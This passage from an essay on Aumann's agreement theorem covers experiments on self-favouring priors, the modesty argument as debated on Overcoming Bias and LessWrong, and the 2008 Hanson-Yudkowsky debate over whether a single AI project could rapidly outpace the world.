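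The experimenters put 48 students into groups of six, and each group played three games. In each game, they picked one of four urns at random. Every urn had two compartments, one with red and green balls and the other with white and black balls. Each compartment held three balls of one colour and one of the other. The students bet on whether the urn belonged to Group 1 or Group 2.

| | Mostly white | Mostly black |
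|---|---|---|
| **Mostly green** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Mostly red** | Group 2 | Group 1 |

Each student first saw one ball in private from the red and green compartment. This ball alone did not indicate the group, since each group has one mostly red urn and one mostly green one. All six students then watched 14 more draws, which in half the games came only from the white and black compartment. Suppose these draws showed clearly that the urn was mostly white. A student who had seen a green ball should then give Group 1 a probability of 3/4, and one who had seen a red ball should give it 1/4. The shared evidence moves their estimates apart even though both students interpret it correctly.

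Before a final bet, the students saw the total of everyone's earlier bets, from which they could learn about each other's private draws. If four of them had seen green and two had seen red, the six balls together would favour a mostly green urn by 9 to 1. All six students should then have put Group 1 at 90%.

Disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 games. Of the 144 final bets, 16 went against the majority of earlier bets, although that majority was right in 21 games. Practice didn't reduce these dissenting bets, which rose from two in the first round of games to five in the second and nine in the third.

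The students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight they gave to other people's. Each additional bet of their own moved their final bet by 0.039, compared with 0.015 for each additional bet by someone else. About 20% of students had favoured one group after the first ball, when they had no reason to. These students gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's, 0.074 against 0.007. Among students who had bet correctly after the first ball, the weights were 0.028 and 0.019, a difference that could be due to chance.

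In the other half of the games, the public draws came from both compartments, and disagreement faded as the draws went on. So the students could learn from balls they saw themselves, but discounted what they had to infer from other people's choices. Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that people underestimate how precise others' information is because they are too sceptical of others' reasoning.

This looks much like a self-favouring prior, since the students had no evidence that they reasoned better than the other five. But those who discounted the others most had also made an elementary mistake, so they may have been confused rather than vain. The experiment also didn't test whether they would have criticised someone else for doing the same.

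Grossman and Owens (2010), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, come closer to isolating the prior. They had people estimate quiz scores from feedback that was unreliable but not slanted. Participants who judged someone else's score were accurate on average, while those who judged their own overestimated it and thought their feedback had been unlucky. Grossman and Owens traced the overestimates to overconfident priors, not to bias in how people used the feedback.

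People can also be selective about whom they believe. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), Oprea and Yuksel had participants take an IQ test and estimate the probability that they had scored in the top half. Each participant had a partner from the same half, so the partner's estimate was evidence about their own rank. When they saw each other's estimates, people raised theirs if the partner was more optimistic but did not lower them if the partner was more pessimistic. But when both partners saw a test result that they knew to be 75% accurate, they gave good and bad news equal and proper weight. The lopsided pattern also did not appear when the question was about a meaningless random outcome.

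These participants knew how to use evidence. They seem to have judged their partner's accuracy by whether they liked the partner's opinion, which is the sort of self-deception Cowen and Hanson describe. But here it moved partners towards the same flattering mistake. It would presumably keep them disagreeing if each preferred a different answer, but the experiment did not test that.

### What our criticisms commit us to

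The weakest step in the argument is the inference from people's complaints to the standard they uphold. Cowen and Hanson did not ask anyone which priors are rational, and they concede that most people would struggle to understand the question. Someone who objects to a judge hearing a case he has a stake in may believe only that we shouldn't trust people's judgement when they stand to gain. They could still think that everyone may give their own reasoning the benefit of the doubt in an argument about history.

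Cowen and Hanson can reply that people hold each other to standards they have never put into words. Most of us, for example, condemn contradictions without having studied logic. And if the judge's fault is believing something flattering without sufficient reason, people who think "I reason better than you" commit the same fault. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses opponents as biased, since that accusation assumes that beliefs shouldn't depend on what suits the believer. It is weaker against someone who disagrees without accusing anybody.

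Another objection is that we can't avoid relying on our own reasoning, because we have nothing else to judge with. That is true, but relying on it doesn't mean ranking it above other people's. John has to use his own eyes and memory to work out that Mary sees better than he does. He also knows his own reasons better than hers, but she is in the same position.

Cowen and Hanson allow for honest disagreement among people who accept self-favouring priors in everyone and stop criticising others for having them, though few people would find that easy.

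### Innocent explanations

Mistakes in calculation are a better excuse for disagreement than lack of time. Running out of time can explain why a gap remains between people's opinions when they stop talking, but not why they can openly predict its direction.

Honest mistakes of this kind do occur. The no-trade theorem, a relative of Aumann's theorem in economics, says that people with a common prior and nothing else to gain from trading should not trade on private information, because an offer to sell is a warning that the seller may know something bad. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani and Guarino found that participants approached the predicted result by learning from the market rather than by reasoning about it. If they had been unwilling to treat others' opinions as evidence, they probably would not have improved so readily. However, mistakes in a market lead to losses, unlike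 mistakes in most arguments about politics or religion.

Mistaken distrust could also explain why disagreement persists. If Mary wrongly thinks that John is careless, she won't move far towards his estimate. John sees this and concludes that she is the careless one. Her false suspicion alone has kept them disagreeing, though both may be seeking the truth.

Cowen and Hanson answer that a small suspicion can justify only a small disagreement. Suppose Mary would put the car's age at five years if she trusted John completely and at three if she ignored him. If she thinks there is a 10% chance he is unreliable, her estimate should be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 years. She can stay near three only if she is almost sure he is unreliable. If she has no evidence for this, her distrust is itself a self-favouring prior.

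Mary may think John's disagreement with her is evidence that he has made a mistake. Minson (2011) describes earlier findings that the more people disagree, the more they blame the other person's bias or error, and suggests that the people with the most to gain from listening will therefore be the least inclined to listen. A wide gap between two people's views shows that somebody has probably made a mistake, but it doesn't show who. John could use the same gap to conclude that the mistake was Mary's.

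Distrust can still be reasonable, since about a fifth of Andreoni and Mylovanov's students did bet badly. But someone who knows only that a fifth of people make this mistake should also wonder whether they are one of them. Innocent explanations can account for a good deal of disagreement, though nobody has measured how much. Cowen and Hanson's argument requires self-favouring priors to be the main cause of most disagreements, but the experiments show only that such priors exist and can have a large effect.

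### The word "dishonest"

Most people take "dishonest" to mean saying what you don't believe, but Cowen and Hanson deny that people who disagree are usually doing this. Several academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, because these academics took honesty to mean reporting the conclusion their own reasoning had reached.

We could defend the word "dishonest" by judging people on how they respond to evidence rather than how sincere they feel. Someone who accepts flattering opinions and ignores unflattering ones is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth. Others would be right to discount what they say, as they would with a liar. Oprea and Yuksel's participants fit this sense of dishonesty quite well.

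But a disagreement can last without any such goal, because someone reasons poorly or because one honest person wrongly believes the other is lying. We would have to see how someone treats welcome and unwelcome evidence before calling them dishonest, even in the functional sense, and we can't learn that from the disagreement alone.

The functional sense also differs from Cowen and Hanson's definition, which requires a double standard. Suppose two people have equally strong self-favouring priors, but one condemns such priors in others while the other accepts them in everybody. Both respond to evidence with the same bias, but only the first is dishonest by Cowen and Hanson's definition. "Hypocritical", which they also use, describes this difference better than "dishonest". It is also harder to misread as an accusation of lying, which matters because a reader who hears that most disagreements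 are dishonest may conclude that their opponents are the dishonest ones.

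## The theorem as a norm on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and in the FOOM debate

Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and its writers soon began asking how people who know Aumann's theorem should behave when they disagree. Two years later, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who worries about superhuman AI, argued on the blog for weeks about the future of AI. Both believed that rational people should not agree to disagree, but they still disagreed when the debate ended.

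### How a theorem became advice

The cryptographer Hal Finney (2006), in *Agreeing to Agree*, read the theorem both as a description of human behaviour, which fails because people disagree all the time, and as a standard for rational thinkers. He took this standard to mean that honest debaters who respect each other can't go on disagreeing about a fact once they know each other's opinions. This leaves out a condition, because in Aumann's four-state example two people know each other's opinions and still rationally disagree.

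Finney noticed that people resist this result more than other findings about bias. They will ruefully admit that humans are overconfident, and even that their own abilities are probably about average, but they won't admit the same of their conclusions. He said the theorem had made him less committed to his own positions. When he kept disagreeing with someone, he knew he had to see that person as irrational and biased.

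Finney considered "let's agree to disagree", which most people say to be polite, closer to an insult, and in a later comment he wrote that "there is no respectful way to agree to disagree". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2018), credits Hanson with the slogan "disagreement is disrespect" and accepts it, because anyone who held another thinker in the highest esteem would trust that thinker's judgement over their own. Yet Caplan also says that some of his opponents, such as Paul Krugman, are clearly smarter than he is. So the disrespect need not be for someone's intelligence and may concern only how they have handled one question, which makes the slogan much milder than it sounds.

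In *Might Disagreement Fade Like Violence?*, Hanson compares the freedom to disagree with the freedom people once had to hit anyone they liked. Strong fighters probably enjoyed that freedom most, much as people who are good at making opponents look stupid enjoy arguing now. A reader objected that communication depends on being allowed to disagree, and the theorem partly supports this. When the first person in Aumann's example repeated "1/2", the second learned something only because the first would have said something else if the facts had been different. If people report agreement because disagreeing is rude, their reports stop carrying information.

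In *Bayesian Judo*, Yudkowsky describes using the theorem in an argument at a dinner party. A man told him that AI was impossible because only God can make a soul. Yudkowsky asked whether building an AI would then disprove his religion. The man retreated to saying that an AI could not have emotions like ours, and when Yudkowsky pressed him again, he suggested that they agree to disagree. Yudkowsky replied that they couldn't, because Aumann had proved that no two rationalists can. He didn't mention that the theorem assumes common priors and common knowledge, and nothing suggests that the two men had either. The man finally said that he had meant nobody could make something eternal. Yudkowsky agreed, though neither of them had disputed this, and they shook hands.

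LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, adopted the norm. Its wiki entry *Aumann Agreement* states the theorem's conditions before drawing advice from it. The entry argues that unless you think my opinions are worse than chance, my believing something is evidence that it is true. That is right, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose you think I am right 55% of the time on questions of some kind, and that my evidence is independent of yours. My saying "yes" should then raise your estimate only from 20% to about 23%, so we can still disagree after both reasoning well.

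### The modesty argument

Yudkowsky had doubts about the norm from the start. In *The Modesty Argument* (2006) he named the rule he thought Hanson was defending, which was that people who still disagree about a fact after discussing their reasons should each keep moving their estimate towards the other's until they agree. One case the bloggers discussed was the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who disagreed with David Lewis despite regarding him as at least his equal. He explained this by saying that he must have some insight he could not communicate. Under the modesty argument, van Inwagen should move towards Lewis's view, because Lewis could claim an incommunicable insight too.

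Finney pointed out in the comments that ideal reasoners don't follow this rule. Suppose two people want to know whether two coins both landed heads, and they know that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time and the second is fair. One sees the first coin land heads and says 50%. The other sees the second coin land heads and says 60%. Each would have said 0% after seeing tails, so each can infer that the other saw heads, and both go to 100%. If they had moved towards each other, they would have ended up between 50% and 60%.

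Yudkowsky replied that he meant the rule for human beings, who do get stuck in open disagreement. But he also thought the rule was backwards, because ideal reasoners agree as a result of aiming for accuracy, while the modesty argument tells people to aim for agreement in the hope of becoming accurate. Accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will five maps that somebody makes up without looking at the city.

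They do have some grounds for this hope, because averaging two people's probabilities improves their average accuracy. Suppose you give evolution a probability of 90% and a creationist gives it 10%. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, and evolution is true, your error is 0.01 and the creationist's is 0.81, an average of 0.41. If you both move to 50%, you each have an error of 0.25. The average has fallen, but only the creationist has become more accurate, and your own error is 25 times as large as before. Yudkowsky thought that someone might agree to this out of altruism, but not because it made creationism any more likely.

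The creationist also thinks the other person is the fool. Yudkowsky answered that you can sometimes know which side you are on. Dreamers may be convinced they are awake, but he argued that this gives people who are awake no reason to doubt that they are. He also cited a customer who spent 27 minutes on the phone trying to explain to Verizon that 0.002 cents is not 0.002 dollars. Five levels of staff, up to a floor manager, told the customer he was wrong. Yudkowsky did not think the customer should have started to doubt his arithmetic.

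The best reply for modesty is that people can also count opinions from outside the conversation. As one commenter noted, the customer could have considered what everyone outside Verizon thinks about dollars and cents. Another added that the five staff members were not independent witnesses, since they all relied on the same computer display, and that conceding the point would have cost the company a lot of money. Hanson said that on evolution he would go with the rough middle of expert opinion, which goes against the creationist, though he admitted that choosing the experts is difficult.

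He also denied that critics of disagreement must provide an exact formula for resolving it. If you give an event a 30% chance of happening and a 90% chance of not happening, an observer can tell that you have made a mistake without knowing the right numbers. Scaling them down to 25% and 75% would at least remove the contradiction, and he suggested meeting in the middle as a similar fix. Some people really are in the Verizon customer's position, but many more think they are. Hanson concluded that until we have some reason to think we make this mistake less than others, we should use the excuse less often than we are inclined to.

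*On Disagreement, Again* adds a check that people can run on themselves. You might disagree with someone because you do better on your preferred tests of intelligence, knowledge and rationality. Hanson asks whether you also defer to most people who do better than you on those tests. If you don't, stubbornness is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than your test results.

Modesty does not require people to throw away their own arguments either. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a 2017 essay, points out that the probability you report already reflects your arguments. If you average it with someone else's and then adjust the result for your arguments, you count them twice.

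These replies work well when many informed people have considered a question. They help less when someone has a new idea that few others have examined, which was the case Yudkowsky cared about most. He wrote in 2008 that people who push a science forward will sometimes have to disagree with their elders, and that "don't" is the wrong advice for them. He had given up his teenage principle that only arguments count, and he accepted some things on authority. He asked how likely the other person was to know something he didn't, but he did not try to work out how much of his own knowledge they had already allowed for, because he had never seen a case where doing so would have helped.

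Yudkowsky could remember one real use of a procedure like Aumann's. After sharing a taxi, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found an extra $20 in the fare money, and each thought it was probably the other's. Each estimated the chance that it was his own, Bostrom at 15% and Yudkowsky at 20%, and they split the money in that ratio, with $8.57 for Bostrom and $11.43 for Yudkowsky.

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky made the case against modesty at greater length. He argued that whole professions can keep making a mistake when nobody in them gains by correcting it, and that outsiders can sometimes tell. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* called two of his examples weak, because he had taken his criticism of the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority and his medical example involved a single patient. The commenter credited the rationalist community with one big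 win, on AI, but wanted to see a track record. That seems fair, since both modest and immodest people should expect to lose some of the time.

### From moving closer to finding the crux

About a year after the FOOM debate, a commenter told Finney that many disagreements might be both honest and reasonable, because evolution has probably given people randomly different priors and habits of calculation, and nobody knows how to resolve these differences. The commenter thought debaters should therefore try to pinpoint the differences before trying to agree. Hanson answered that people can resolve a disagreement by moving towards each other, and that he would call it irrational to refuse if refusing made them less accurate on average. The commenter asked how far they should move, and what the average was supposed to be taken over. Without answers, people who accept the modesty argument know to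 move towards each other but not how far.

This helps explain why interest shifted towards better ways of discussing reasons. According to the LessWrong Wiki, careful discussion is probably the only way to approximate Aumann agreement outside well-functioning prediction markets. The best-known method is Double Crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops. Each person looks for a *crux*, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out false. They keep looking until they find a claim that is a crux for both of them but that they disagree about, then discuss or test that claim instead of the original question.

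Double Crux doesn't require the two people to share a prior, and they learn something from it even if neither changes their mind. It is also closer to how people settle small disagreements without thinking, such as when the next bus will come. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* observes that people often settle these too quickly to notice that they disagreed.

### The FOOM debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts the two wrote in November and December 2008. "FOOM" is the hypothesis that one AI project could improve itself so fast that it gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected this. He thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture and good architecture comes from a few deep insights, so a project that had them could build an AI able to redesign itself. Hanson thought minds depend mostly on content, which many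 developers would accumulate and share. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others.

Hanson imagined a system finding twenty insights, each of which made it twice as effective and so helped it find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had also seen no sign in AI research that so many powerful insights remained to be found.

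On 6 December, in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky discussed the disagreement itself. He wrote that he and Hanson both believed two rationalists should not have common knowledge of a disagreement "unless something is very wrong". When a disagreement outlasted the first exchange, he expected its real sources to be hard to communicate or expose, such as an intuition, a professional habit or self-deception. People often told him they rejected his views because he had no PhD. He suspected they had rejected the views on sight and found this reason afterwards, and that getting a PhD would have changed little. Hanson replied that credentials can be one of many factors that together determine an estimate.

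The next day, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky knew that the rest of the field didn't, and why, if he had such revolutionary clues, he couldn't tell anyone. Someone who takes the theorem seriously would naturally ask this, because a person with evidence that others lack may be right to disagree with them, but can usually share it. If Yudkowsky had seen nothing that other researchers hadn't, his confidence had to come from trusting his own reasoning more than theirs.

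Yudkowsky answered on 8 December with *True Sources of Disagreement*. He had exhausted himself on a walk, asking what he thought he knew about the importance of large insights and why he thought he knew it. He could not examine Hanson's reasoning in the same way, but he guessed that Hanson, as an economist, treated AIs as black boxes that behaved like human workers and cost less. Yudkowsky wanted to look inside the box and ask what would happen if someone made the mind bigger, faster or different in design. He noted that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter the volume of a human's, but that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human.

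Hanson had objected that arguments of this kind use abstractions nobody has vetted. Yudkowsky doubted that this was Hanson's "true rejection", his real reason for disagreeing, since Hanson's own model of economic growth with machine intelligence seemed no better vetted. Hanson replied that thousands of specialists had spent decades vetting models of growth and were in the best position to judge. Yudkowsky said that their experience was only with humans. The two men had gone from arguing about AI to arguing about which experts to trust, a problem Hanson had also met in defending modesty.

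Hanson and Yudkowsky looked for a referee. When Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already discussed the question. He said he avoided citing one scientist who agreed with him for the same reason, because he had "explicitly contaminated" the man's views on some points.

### How distrust keeps two people apart

In *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, on 10 December, Yudkowsky used a calculation to explain how such a disagreement can last. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and your evidence makes you 80% sure that it came up heads (odds of 4 to 1). You tell another person, who has independent evidence, and they answer 25% (odds of 1 to 3). Odds from independent evidence multiply, so if the other person fully counted your evidence, the odds from their own must have been 1 to 12, because 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. You should then move to 25%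 as well.

But perhaps they thought you were overconfident and counted your evidence as only 2 to 1. Then their own evidence was 1 to 6, because 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. If you still trust your 4 to 1, combining it with their 1 to 6 gives odds of 4 to 6, or 40%. The original post and the book both print 57%, which does not follow. When a reader caught a slip in the post's numbers, Yudkowsky accepted the correction and joked that this was finally a justified disagreement.

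The whole gap between 25% and 40% comes from a disagreement about how reliable you are, and Yudkowsky did not assume that you would be right about this. Your arguments may have felt like 40 to 1, and you may have discounted them to 4 to 1 to allow for your own irrationality, while the other person thinks you should have discounted them more. You can see more of your own thinking than they can, but you also have more reason to judge it too favorably. Yudkowsky thought that would-be rationalists fail to agree because an argument about reliability "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

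He listed three reasons people might give for continuing to disagree: the other person is clearly making flawed arguments, ignoring counterarguments, or trusting themselves too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists.

Hanson replied briefly that if you knew the other person would hold out against you only when one of these things was clearly true of you, their holding out would show that it was, and you would back down. The same goes for them. So two people can keep using these reasons against each other only if they don't trust each other to use them properly. Hanson's point is strong, and it applied to him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written earlier that year that he couldn't honestly promise to stay in a room with Hanson until they agreed about the future of AI, because he didn't trust Hanson that much.

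The debate also ended before Hanson and Yudkowsky had settled what they disagreed about. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was claiming that an AI could grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right, and the next day, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. That post lists his positions without defending them and gives no probabilities. The two never quite got as far as stating probabilities for the same event, which is where Aumann's conversations begin.

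Even so, any reader could have predicted that Yudkowsky's next post would favour a faster and more local takeoff than Hanson's. Two people who shared a prior and trusted each other's reasoning could not have openly disagreed in such a predictable direction. By the standard both men accepted, something was very wrong, though we can't tell from the posts alone which of them was at fault.

Fast progress in AI would not by itself show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about the future, because Hanson also thought it worth watching for a transition, sometime in the next century, to a world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. Their forecasts differ more clearly on whether one project will leave the others behind. Yudkowsky expected one project to break away once an AI could strongly sustain its own improvement, so a close race between developers would count against him only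 if it continued after that point.
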